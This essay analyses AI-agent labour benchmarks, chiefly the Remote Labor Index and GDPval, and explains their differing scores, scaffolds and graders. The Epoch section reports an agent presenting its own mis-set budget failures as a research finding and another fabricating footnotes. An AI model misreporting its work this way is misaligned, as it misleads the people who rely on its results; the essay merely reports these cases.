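Suppose three projects are priced at $100, $200 and $700, and an AI completes only the $200 one acceptably, at a cost of $5. The total cost falls from $1,000 to $805, so autoflation is 19.5%. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's leaderboard, describes a related measure called cost savings, which averages the percentage saved on each project. Here the savings are 0%, 97.5% and 0%, which average 32.5%. The two measures can differ a lot when AI does well on cheap projects and badly on expensive ones, or the reverse.

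Both measures overstate the benefit to a real buyer. They leave out the cost of failed attempts and of checking the work, as though the buyer knew in advance which projects the AI would complete. Autoflation also counts the cheapest success by any of the agents tested, so the buyer would have to know which agent to choose.

### The results of October 2025

Mazeika and colleagues tested six agents. Manus passed 2.5% of projects, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each passed 2.1%, GPT-5 1.7%, ChatGPT agent 1.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. Each agent passed only two to six projects, so their order means little.

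The agents' successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and simple code. They separated vocals from music, made sound effects for a retro video game and wrote reports. Manus produced two Halloween advertisements for Facebook that used the client's recipe photographs and discount code, and Sonnet 4.5 built an interactive chart for a website.

To find out why agents failed, the researchers sorted the written justifications from about 400 evaluations by type of failure. A deliverable could fall into more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

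| Problem | Share of AI deliverables | Typical case |
|---|---:|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | An 8-second video where the client wanted 8 minutes |
| Corrupted, empty or unusable files | 17.6% | A file in a format the client can't use |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

Some of these problems look easy to fix, since an agent that opened its own video would have noticed that it lasted only eight seconds. But poor quality was the most common problem, and better checking doesn't make a childlike drawing professional. Even when the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to take and inspect screenshots of its files, only five of its projects passed.

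### The 2026 scaffold and budgets

Scores rose slowly over the next few months. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 3.75%, and Opus 4.6 reached 4.17% in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's scaffold for office work. Newer models didn't always do better. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25%, less than several older systems.

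In its July 2026 update, the Center for AI Safety gave the agents much more time and resources. It ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, the companies' coding agents for developers, on a desktop with software such as Blender for 3D modeling and Audacity for sound. The agents had up to 24 hours per project, compared with a default of one hour for the computer-operating agents of 2025, and could use a data-center graphics processor for heavy work such as rendering.

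The Center for AI Safety added a critic, a second agent that sends work back for revision, because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. The critic opens the files and compares them with the brief, and the two agents continue until the critic accepts the work or the money runs out.

The budget was $50 per project for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token, the small unit of text by which AI companies charge. The center chose these limits so that agents wouldn't reach them on too many projects. In 2025 the limit was $30, but agents spent an average of $2.34 and none reached it, so a higher limit alone would have made little difference. An agent is likely to spend more when a critic keeps sending its work back. A $50 budget is a quarter of the median project's price, so the cost of an attempt is no longer trivial.

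### The July results and Fable 5's two scores

GPT-5.5 passed on 15 projects (6.3%), Opus 4.8 on 20 (8.3%) and Fable 5 on 38 (15.8%). The gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be chance, but Fable 5's lead is probably too large for that.

Many reports, including Import AI on 6 July, give Fable 5's score as 16.1%. This was the first published figure, and according to The Decoder it covered only 218 of the 240 projects because the US government restricted access to the model. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and later restored it.

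*AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the Center for AI Safety said at the time that the 22 missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty. The Center also gave a worst-case score of 14.6%, which assumed that Fable 5 would fail all 22. Passing 35 of the first 218 projects would give a score of 16.1% and a worst case of 35/240, or 14.6%. The Center now gives 15.8%, which is 38/240. Fable 5 therefore seems to have passed three of the last 22 projects, slightly below its rate on the others. The 15.8% figure is better to use because it covers all 240 projects.

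The July update gives automation rates but not dollars earned, so it doesn't show directly whether Fable 5 succeeded as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. It probably did, because the Center for AI Safety found that longer projects were no harder for AI than short ones, and in the original data longer projects tended to cost more.

### A ring, an advertisement and a floor plan

The Center for AI Safety shows what GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 produced for three of the projects. In one, a client wants to see an engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone, a pointed oval, instead of its rectangular, emerald-cut one. The client supplies a photograph and a table of specifications, and asks for a 3D model and photorealistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring looks much better than those of earlier models, but up close, the prongs that hold the stone have a crude, rounded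 design that a professional jeweler wouldn't deliver.

Another client wants a one-minute animated advertisement for Skyline Tree Services and supplies only a recorded voiceover. The agent has to invent the characters, scenes and style, and match the timing of the pictures to the voice. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed what appears to be the same commission in 2025. The newer models' animations are smoother and follow the voiceover better.

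The third example is the apartment with the bathroom that needs redesigning. The original brief, which Mazeika and colleagues reproduce, is much longer than the summary suggests. The client wants three bathroom designs, each with at least three pictures, a materials board and the 3D model. The client also wants six furniture layouts for the whole apartment, one of them worked out in detail with separate plans for the lighting, electrical outlets, floor finishes and toilet installation. The agent must also trace the old property drawing to scale. It starts with a metric drawing but has to give the furniture sizes in feet and inches.

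This comes to more than two dozen files, and they have to be consistent. A window misplaced on the traced plan will also be misplaced in the furniture layouts, and perhaps in the pictures. The newer AI models drew visibly more accurate floor plans and made more detailed 3D models, and Fable 5's were the best.

GPT-5.5 made its bathroom picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model, which shows why the client's list of files matters. The picture might satisfy a client who only wanted an idea of the new bathroom. But a client who wanted to move the sink, or give the 3D file to a builder, would find that the file didn't contain the room in the picture.

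None of Fable 5's three deliverables would have passed. These examples help explain the score of 15.8%. The work had become good enough to impress at first glance, but on most projects an evaluator who opened the files could still find a reason to reject it.

### Replacing the evaluators with AI

The Center for AI Safety's automated grader, which badly overestimated GPT-5.5, was an agent that opened both deliverables in real applications before giving a verdict. The researchers adjusted its strictness until its results for four older models (Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max) matched the human evaluators' combined pass rate of 3.3%. They then used it on two models that were not used in the adjustment.

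| Model | Human evaluators | Automated grader | Overestimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Four older models | 3.3% | About 3% | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The grader's ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. But a grader can be accurate on bad work without being able to recognize good work. Almost any inspection would reveal the mistakes older models made, while many newer models' mistakes can be found only by operating the software, which AI agents still did poorly. The grader therefore shared some of the weaknesses of the agents it was judging.

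The underlying models have improved since July, so a better grader may already exist. But adjusting it to match past human verdicts wouldn't be enough to show that it works, because this grader had matched them too. Researchers would need new human verdicts for each generation of models, which would remove much of the saving.

### The scores of November 2026

Besides the scores for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's comparison table gives 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. It has no score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

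The table below gives the main results since the launch. The project counts are calculated from the percentages, which all correspond to whole numbers out of 240.

| Agent or model | Reported | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 0.8% | 2 |
| ChatGPT agent | October 2025 | 1.3% | 3 |
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 2.1% | 5 |
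| Grok 4 | October 2025 | 2.1% | 5 |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Before July 2026 | 1.3% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Before July 2026 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | Before July 2026 | 2.9% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Before July 2026 | 3.8% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Before July 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
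| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

With only 240 projects, a score of 41.3% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, if the projects are treated as a random sample of similar work. Fable 5.2's lead is far larger than that. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are one project apart, which is too small a difference to rank one above the other.

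For these scores, Fable 5.2 ran at "high" effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons, while the other models ran at their highest available setting. Anthropic's models had their usual safeguards switched on. The product page doesn't state the budget, the scaffold or who graded the work. For the rest of the method, Anthropic refers readers to its system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model.

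The choice of graders matters most when comparing the November scores with earlier ones, because the automated grader badly overestimated newer models in July. According to the Center for AI Safety, Scale Labs runs the human evaluations for the index and invites developers to submit their models, so it may well have graded the November models too. That would make the scores comparable in this respect. All four scores are also consistent with a total of 240 projects, which suggests that the models attempted the complete set.

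If Fable 5.2 succeeded as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones, its successful projects would be worth about $59,000 at the freelancers' prices. This figure is based on work that people had already done and doesn't measure what a buyer would now pay an AI company. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, also warns against reading 41.3% as the share of jobs that will disappear, since the projects are a restricted sample.

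### Better models or better scaffolds?

The top score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, but the models, scaffolds and budgets all changed during that time. The best way to separate their effects would be to run an old model in the new scaffold and a new model in the old one. The Center for AI Safety reports no such test in its July update, though it plans a more careful study of the effect of spending.

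The 2025 results suggest that a better scaffold couldn't have helped the models of the time much. Mazeika and colleagues tried GPT-5 in two scaffolds, and it passed on four projects when it worked through typed commands but only two when it could also see the screen and use a mouse. Models that did worse with a screen and mouse would presumably have gained little from a desktop full of professional software.

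The step to the July scores is the hardest to interpret. Opus 4.6 passed on 10 projects in Claude Cowork, and Opus 4.8 passed on 20 in the new scaffold with the critic. The newer model, the critic and the longer working time could each account for much of that doubling. Fable 5 passed on 38 in the same kind of scaffold as Opus 4.8. Its dollar budget was three times as large, but its tokens cost more, so it got less than three times as much computation. The change of model probably explains most of the difference between those two scores.

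The largest increase by far was from 43 projects with Fable 5.1 to 99 with Fable 5.2. Anthropic presumably tested both in the same way, since its table compares them, and if so, a scaffold can't explain the gap. Higher effort can't either, because Fable 5.2, unlike Fable 5.1, ran below its highest setting. Price could have helped a little. Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less per token, so a fixed budget would buy 25% more tokens, but that seems unlikely to have more than doubled the score.

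It is less clear what changed in the model. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for 3D design, hardware components and animation, and these kinds of work make up much of the index. Fable 5.2 also reads charts far better than Fable 5.1, scoring 73.4% against 44.8% on a test of visual chart recognition. But GPT-6 Astra scores 71.0% on that test and completes only half as many projects as Fable 5.2, so better vision explains at most part of the improvement.

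Better models therefore seem to explain most of the rise, at least when counted in projects. The new scaffold may have added up to ten projects in the step from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, while the step from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 added 56. This estimate depends on Anthropic having used the same setup for both versions of Fable. It is also unclear how well Fable 5.2 would do without a critic, 24 hours and a generous budget, which a buyer may not want to pay for on a $200 job.

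## Why the two tests gave such different results

The same model scored very differently on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons with experts in GDPval but passed only 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5.5 later won or tied 84.9% of its GDPval comparisons and passed 6.3% of the projects. The gap remained with a better model, so most of it must come from differences between the tests.

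Early explanations focused on differences in the work being tested. Mazeika and colleagues described GDPval as a test of tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. They thought it showed how much AI could help workers, but not whether AI could complete whole projects. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on AI and economic policy, attributed the different results to the content and context of the tasks. Brand and Burnham were not surprised by the Remote Labor Index's low scores, because its projects take people longer than GDPval's tasks and AI models are generally weaker with images, video and sound than with text.

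The table compares the two designs as they were in 2025.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | One deliverable, usually a single file | A whole commission, sometimes dozens of files |
| Median human time | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Information supplied | Everything needed | Everything needed |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Video, 3D models, graphics, audio |
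| Graders' question | Which version is better? | Is the AI's version as good, and would a client accept it? |
| Graders | Experts who aren't told which version is the AI's | Trained evaluators who know which is the AI's |
| AI's tools | Web search and software for making office files | A command line or a basic desktop, plus media generators for some agents |

### Longer work and the chain model

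One mistake can ruin a project, so longer projects give an agent more chances to fail. Suppose a project has *n* steps and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so a mistake in one doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. The chance of getting the first two steps right is *p* × *p*, and the chance of getting them all right is

P(success) = *p*^*n*

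An agent that gets 90% of steps right (*p* = 0.9) would then complete:

| Steps | Chance of success |
|---:|---:|
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 30 | 4% |

The same agent would look capable in a test of short tasks and almost useless in a test of long projects, even if both needed the same skills. GDPval win rates fall as tasks get longer, which fits this model.

The model also lets us estimate how large the gap should be. If the number of steps grows in proportion to human working time, an 11.5-hour project has 2.3 times as many steps as a 5-hour task. A success rate of *s* on the tasks should then become *s*^2.3 on the projects, so GPT-5's 39% would fall to about 11% and GPT-5.5's 84.9% to about 69%. Their actual scores on the projects were 1.7% and 6.3%. Length could therefore explain much of GPT-5's low score but very little of GPT-5.5's.

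Researchers often describe a model by its time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete reliably. This makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index's projects by how long they had taken the professionals and compared the models' pass rates. The rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer.

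The three models in that update passed only 73 projects between them, so a gentle decline with project length could have gone unnoticed. But under the chain model with *p* = 0.9, the pass rate on 5-step projects would be 14 times the rate on 30-step projects, a difference that would have been hard to miss.

The chain model could still be partly right if working hours are a poor measure of steps. Brand and Burnham concluded from the ten public projects that multimedia work takes people a long time because it involves many fiddly details. A 3D model of earbuds with five product animations, for example, took 60 hours. An agent may do much of that work with a single script. The Center for AI Safety found that current models finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly.

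The assumption of independent steps is also doubtful. An agent that can't judge a 3D shape will probably fail every step that requires it, while an agent that can may get them all right. In the extreme case, an agent that has all the skills for one project in six and lacks an essential skill for the rest would pass about 17% of projects, whatever their length.

Checking also weakens the effect of length. If an agent finds and repairs a share *c* of its mistakes, its reliability at each step rises from *p* to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). With *p* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.8, that is 98%, and the chance of completing 30 steps rises from 4% to 55%. The agents of July 2026 had a critic to look for mistakes and up to 24 hours to correct them. The agents of 2025 had no such critic, so the chain model may describe their failures better, but they passed too few projects to test this.

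Short and long projects may also involve different kinds of work. If short projects include more music and long ones more coding, the overall pass rate could stay flat across lengths even though longer coding projects are harder than shorter ones. The Center accepts that longer coding tasks tend to be harder for AI.

The number of hours therefore explains the gap between the tests poorly, but the number of different items a client orders may explain it better. At least three quarters of GDPval's public tasks call for no more than one file, while the apartment project in the Remote Labor Index calls for more than two dozen, including drawings, pictures and a 3D model. An agent must be able to make all of them to succeed, however many hours the project would take a person.

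### How much the prompt explains

Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of context by shortening GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter prompts left out where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and exactly how to format the result. Human experts rated GPT-5's work lower than with the full prompts. GPT-5 had the most trouble working out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the task set, so its win rates can't be compared directly with the 39% in the main results.

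Graders rated 89% of GDPval's public prompts as well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as a request at work. They considered 8% too vague and less than 3% too detailed. The prompts may still save the AI some work, because in an office somebody often has to find out what is needed before anyone can write a clear request.

There is little sign that the Remote Labor Index supplies less context than GDPval, so context probably doesn't explain the gap between their results. According to Brand and Burnham, both tests supply the necessary information and nothing irrelevant. The index's briefs do leave more to taste. For a tree-care advertisement, for example, the client supplied only a voiceover. Some of the freelancers may also have asked their clients questions or revised a draft, whereas Mazeika and colleagues told the agents not to ask any questions. This puts the AI at a disadvantage,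 but probably not enough to account for a 94% failure rate.

Missing or disorganized context seems to matter more in APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor that deliberately includes it. The test covers work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and hides the relevant documents among files from unrelated projects. Its tasks take experts only about two hours, yet when Brand and Burnham compared the tests in February 2026, the top score was 30%, against 74% on GDPval. The messy files may be only part of the reason, because Mercor also revised tasks to make them harder for AI. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index probably both overstate how well AI would do in a real office, but that doesn't explain why their scores differ.

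### Preferred by an expert or accepted by a client

GDPval's graders choose the deliverable they prefer, so strengths can make up for weaknesses. A report with clearer charts can beat the expert's report even if it leaves out a minor section. In the Remote Labor Index, a single serious flaw is enough to fail a project. The Lowdown Blog (2026) describes a commission for a web-based video game with a brewing theme. The best AI version was playable but left out the theme. A grader comparing it with the human's game might prefer the AI's if it were more fun, but a client who ordered a game about brewing could reasonably refuse it.

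This difference in standards explains less of the gap than it might seem to. Experts judged only about 29% of GPT-5's losing deliverables in GDPval to be unfit for use. If they had scored work on whether it was usable rather than better than the expert's, GPT-5's score would have risen from 39% to roughly 80%. Acceptance is the easier standard for most office documents because many reports that are slightly worse than an expert's are still usable.

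The agents in the Remote Labor Index would also have done poorly under a different standard. Manus, the best of them in 2025, had an Elo rating that implied about a 6% chance of equaling the professional in a direct comparison, far below the 47.6% that Claude Opus 4.1 achieved in GDPval. Many of the agents' files were crude or unusable, and most graders would have rejected them under either standard.

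### One apartment, two verdicts

The standard matters more when AI work is mostly good but has one serious flaw. An example is GPT-5.5's version of the apartment project, which included a bathroom picture made with an image generator and a malformed 3D model.

If GDPval were grading GPT-5.5's files, an architect would compare them with the professional's, without knowing who made which, and decide which set was better overall. The bad 3D model would count against GPT-5.5, but the architect might forgive it if the plans were clear and the pictures were good. Under the Remote Labor Index's rules, an evaluator would check whether the client got what they ordered. The client ordered a 3D model of the redesigned room and didn't get a usable one, so the evaluator could fail the project without looking at the furniture layouts.

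The tests also score split votes differently. If one of three graders preferred GPT-5.5's folder, GDPval would record one win in three comparisons. The Remote Labor Index uses the majority decision, so that one vote would add nothing to the score.

GDPval, however, probably wouldn't include the whole commission as one task. Suppose its task writers split the work into six tasks: the floor plan, the furniture layouts, the lighting and electrical plans, the materials board, the bathroom pictures and the 3D model. An AI that matched the professional on everything except the 3D model would score 83% on GDPval and zero on the Remote Labor Index. In GDPval, the generated picture would count as a success because nobody would have a 3D file to compare it with.

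A missing skill can therefore lower a model's score only slightly in GDPval but reduce it almost to zero in the Remote Labor Index. The overall effect depends on how often the projects need that skill.

### Documents and spreadsheets, or 3D models and video

Brand and Burnham found that more than half of GDPval's tasks involve research, and the output is usually text or office files. The Remote Labor Index is mostly multimedia work, partly because Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing, which AI could already do fairly well. The choice of fields can greatly affect a score. For example, if writing had made up a quarter of the index and agents had passed half of those projects, the top score in 2025 would have been about 14% instead of 2.5%, though nobody knows the true figures.

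GDPval does include some multimedia work. Patwardhan and colleagues list film and video editors, audio and video technicians, and producers and directors among its occupations. These three make up 15 of the 220 public tasks, or about 7%. Other occupations, such as mechanical engineers, also need some 3D or visual work. But a model that lost every comparison on those 15 tasks could still score 93%, so a serious weakness in making video could easily go unnoticed in GDPval's overall score.

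In GDPval, AI did worse on plain text than on more visual file types, which complicates the idea that it is simply better at words than at anything visual. Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain text, 45% on spreadsheets, 46% on PDFs and 48% on slides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory on real-world knowledge work* (2025). GPT-5 won 22% on plain text and 36% on spreadsheets. The Decoder suggests that neat formatting sways graders even when the content is no better. The plain-text tasks may also be harder.

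Doing well on slides is poor evidence that an AI can make a 3D model or a video. It can make a slide by writing code that places text and charts on a page, and it can find most mistakes by looking at the page briefly. To check a 3D model of a bathroom, it has to look at it from several angles and compare it with the plan, and to check a video, it has to watch the movement and hear whether the sound matches.

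The successes and failures in the Remote Labor Index roughly follow this distinction. Standard software can do most of the audio jobs that agents completed successfully in 2025 without the agent hearing much, and the interactive charts needed only code. Mazeika and colleagues found that many failures occurred because agents couldn't check and correct their work, particularly in architecture, game development and web development, where checking means looking at the result, listening to it or interacting with it.

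Each agent passed at most six projects in 2025, too few to compare fields precisely. But the difference in fields, unlike the chain model, explains why GPT-5.5 could do so well on office work and still fail nearly all of the index's projects, including the short ones.

### The agents' tools in 2025

The models tested in GDPval had tools that suited the work. OpenAI gave its models web search, a place to run code and many programs for making and reading files, including the free office suite LibreOffice. It tested Claude through Anthropic's app, which could create office files.

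The first agents in the Remote Labor Index were less well equipped. Some worked on a Linux desktop with little relevant software installed and a default limit of one hour. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop and Fusion 360, a popular 3D design program, don't run on Linux, so agents had to use weaker alternatives. Agents that worked through typed commands relied on separate generators for images, speech and video. The video generator, Google's Veo 3, often garbled text, so a model could fail a project because of Veo's weaknesses. The agent that submitted 8 seconds of video instead of 8 minutes may have submitted a single clip from the generator.

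Brand and Burnham concluded that the original setup probably understated what the models could do. The index's developers told them that Claude Opus 4.5 was later tested with more software and much more time, but it still scored only about 4%. Even with the much better setup used in July 2026, GPT-5.5 failed about 94% of projects.

The effects of tools and ability are hard to separate because an agent has to be able to use the tools. Blender, a 3D modeling program, may not help a model that can't interpret a screenshot of a room, but it becomes valuable once the model can tell that a wall is in the wrong place. Some of the tools added early in 2026 may have contributed little until better models could use them.

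### Who graded the work

The Remote Labor Index's evaluators knew which work was the AI's, which could have made them harsher than GDPval's graders. But when two of the researchers regraded a sample, they found that the rate of mistaken failing grades was likely no more than 5.8%. Even without those mistakes, the best score in 2025 could hardly have been above 10%.

The regrading doesn't fully rule out bias, because the two researchers may have shared the evaluators' expectations. A blind regrade by working architects and animators would be better evidence. Still, even an evaluator with no prejudice against AI would reject an empty file or a childlike drawing.

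Random disagreement among graders probably raised the lower GDPval scores a little, because even a very weak model will win a few comparisons if some graders choose more or less by chance. GPT-4o won only 12.5%, so chance can't have added more than about 12.5 percentage points to a weak model's score. Chance adds less in the Remote Labor Index, because two of the three evaluators have to make the same mistake and the researchers rechecked every success. Differences in grading might therefore account for several percentage points of the original gap, but not for most of it.

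### Missing abilities or a lasting limit

Jason Hausenloy, who co-wrote the Remote Labor Index paper, said "the key question in the AI field at the moment" was whether AI needs minor tweaks or fundamental breakthroughs to do real work, according to The Lowdown Blog. Gemini 3 Pro had just scored 1.3%, so either answer was possible. Since then the top score has risen to 41.3%. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 99 projects, which it couldn't have done if AI had some lasting inability to take a project from the brief to the final files. AI may still have trouble with projects that require conversations with clients or colleagues, which neither test includes.

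The evidence best supports explaining the gap by both the skills the tests require and the way they are scored. The Remote Labor Index draws on fields in which the models of 2025 lacked important skills, and its all-or-nothing scoring means that a single missing skill can fail a whole project. GDPval mostly tests work in which those skills matter less, and it gives separate credit for separate deliverables. Unsuitable tools also somewhat lowered the first scores on the index. Working hours, context and grading seem to have mattered less.

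The sharp rise during 2026 fits this explanation. If many projects need the same missing skill, a model that learns it will start passing many of them at once. Better vision alone doesn't explain Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra, so Fable 5.2 may also have become better at making 3D objects and animations, or at using the software.

But the chain model could also explain the rise. For a project of 30 steps, an increase in reliability from 88.5% to 97% per step would raise the chance of success from about 2.6% to 40%. The top score rose by almost exactly this much, and making fewer mistakes would be enough to produce that rise without any new skill. So the size of the jump doesn't show which explanation is right.

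Models passed long projects about as often as short ones. This is a reason to favor missing skills as the explanation, because a general fall in mistakes should have left short projects much easier than long ones. But the Center for AI Safety measured this when the best model passed only 38 projects, and it noted that the pattern may change as models improve. Fable 5.2 passed 99, which would allow a better test. If it passes most projects in some fields and few in others, regardless of length, particular skills are probably still missing. If its failures are mostly among the longest projects in every field, reliability has become the main obstacle.

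## Tests of partial success, reliability and sustained office work

A pass in the Remote Labor Index means that a client would probably have accepted one set of files. It doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again with the same brief, and a fail doesn't show how close the agent came. Neither result is much evidence about salaried work, where nobody supplies a complete brief and a careless email can do harm long before the work is finished. Several evaluations from 2026 address these gaps, mostly with office work.

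### Epoch's attempt to hand over its own tasks

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes an informal trial from February in which senior researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks from Epoch's own work. The agents failed all three. Claude Code rebuilt the web page for an economic model, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article, but after about forty comments it still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, copied a finished article onto a publishing site but made up the footnotes, and at one point held its cursor over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

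By October the trial had grown into the Epoch Automation Reports. Six leading models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. As Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief*, each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

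Hong and colleagues graded the results with the requirements they would apply to an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average rubric score of 65%. Epoch would hand over a task to a model that scored 100% on it. It would have rejected or revised every one of these submissions from an employee.

Some of the missing 35% was serious. One task involved a pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the token budget (the limit on how much text a model can produce) so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A rubric may count this as one or two unmet requirements, but anyone who relied on the experiment would have been misled about those abilities.

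Fable 5.1 failed differently in graphic design. Although it had many examples of Epoch's style, it produced a chart so crammed with information that it communicated little. Epoch's designer made a clean, simple chart from the same assignment. The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required them to pick up a pattern from examples or decide what mattered.

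Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks that AI already does well keeps the test useful for measuring progress, but it also lowers the score. If charting had stayed in as a twelfth, equally weighted task with a perfect score, the average would have been about 68%.

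In November Epoch tested six models again, this time including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, November issue). The previous best was 169. A model can therefore lead on benchmarks in general and still not do a research assistant's work well enough to be left unsupervised. The new models may still have been better at Epoch's tasks, since a model that improved from 65% to 90% of the requirements would fall short of the standard.

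The reports cover only 11 tasks, all from a small organization that studies AI, so they can't show how much office work AI could take over elsewhere. Their advantage is that Epoch's staff both set the standard and bear the consequences, since they have to publish any bad chart they accept.

### Average scores and finished tasks

An average rubric score of 65% could come from a worker who completes 65 out of 100 tasks perfectly and returns the other 35 blank. An employer could hand over a lot of work to this person, since a blank page is easy to notice. The same average could also come from a worker who gets 65% of every task right and finishes none of them, and Epoch's results look much more like this second case.

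The 122 public tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* come from 55 sub-industries and include laying out a circuit board, calculating legal fees from a billing register and finding out why a payment system has failed. The test reports two figures for each model. The pass rate is the share of tasks the agent completed in full, while the score is the average result across all tasks, with credit for partly correct work.

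The last column below is calculated from the other two, on the assumption that a completed task scores 100%.

| Model | Pass rate | Average score | Average score on failed tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% | 58% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 48.4% | 26% |
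| MiniMax M3.1 Flash, in Codex | 29.5% | 58.9% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.7% | 26.5% | 22% |

Gemini 4 Carbon finished 56 of the 122 tasks, or 46%. Its average score was higher, at 77.4%, because it also earned partial credit on the other 66 tasks, averaging 58%. How useful that unfinished work is depends on the task. A circuit board with one missing connection might earn most of the points, but it wouldn't work. A storyboard with one weak shot might need only ten minutes of an editor's time.

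Partial credit can also change how models rank. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 37 tasks and MiniMax M3.1 Flash completed 36, so they are nearly equal for a buyer who wants finished work. MiniMax's average score is more than ten points higher because its failed attempts came closer to passing. A buyer who wanted drafts for an employee to finish might well prefer MiniMax, provided the employee could find the mistakes without redoing the whole task.

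A computer program grades this test by comparing each result with a hidden reference answer. This method avoids the leniency of the AI grader that the Center for AI Safety tried on the Remote Labor Index, but it works only when a program can check whether an answer is good, so it suits the legal fees better than the storyboard. The leaderboard has no results for Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so 45.9% may understate what the best models can now do.

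Scores are much lower on MBABench 2.0, another office test listed by Snorkel AI, in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets. GPT-6 Astra has the highest pass rate, 15.8% (about 16 of 101 tasks), when it runs in Codex. The same model passes only 7.9% (eight tasks) in ChatGPT, apparently because the scaffold is different.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An employer who hands over a recurring task needs it done properly each time. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of getting a weekly payroll report right, and one week's result has no effect on the next. The chance of getting every report right shrinks with each week, just as the chance of completing a project shrinks with each step in the chain model. The chance of at least one success grows instead. If *p* is the chance of success and *k* is the number of attempts, then

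P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Over three weeks, the agent has a 99% chance of producing at least one correct report but only a 51% chance of getting all three right. Even an agent that is right 99% of the time has only a 59% chance of getting through a year of weekly reports without a mistake.

A success rate of 80% could also come from an agent that always succeeds on 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 20. An employer could give this agent the 80 tasks and keep a person for the rest, once a trial had shown which tasks those were. GDPval's win-or-tie rate can't distinguish between these two agents, because it averages the results of repeated attempts, and the Remote Labor Index's automation rate can't distinguish between them either.

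*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference by having each model do the same 100 simulated office workdays three times. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest reasoning effort, succeeded on 68.2% of single runs. The table compares its results with what the two extreme cases would predict at that success rate.

| | At least once in three runs | On a single run | All three times |
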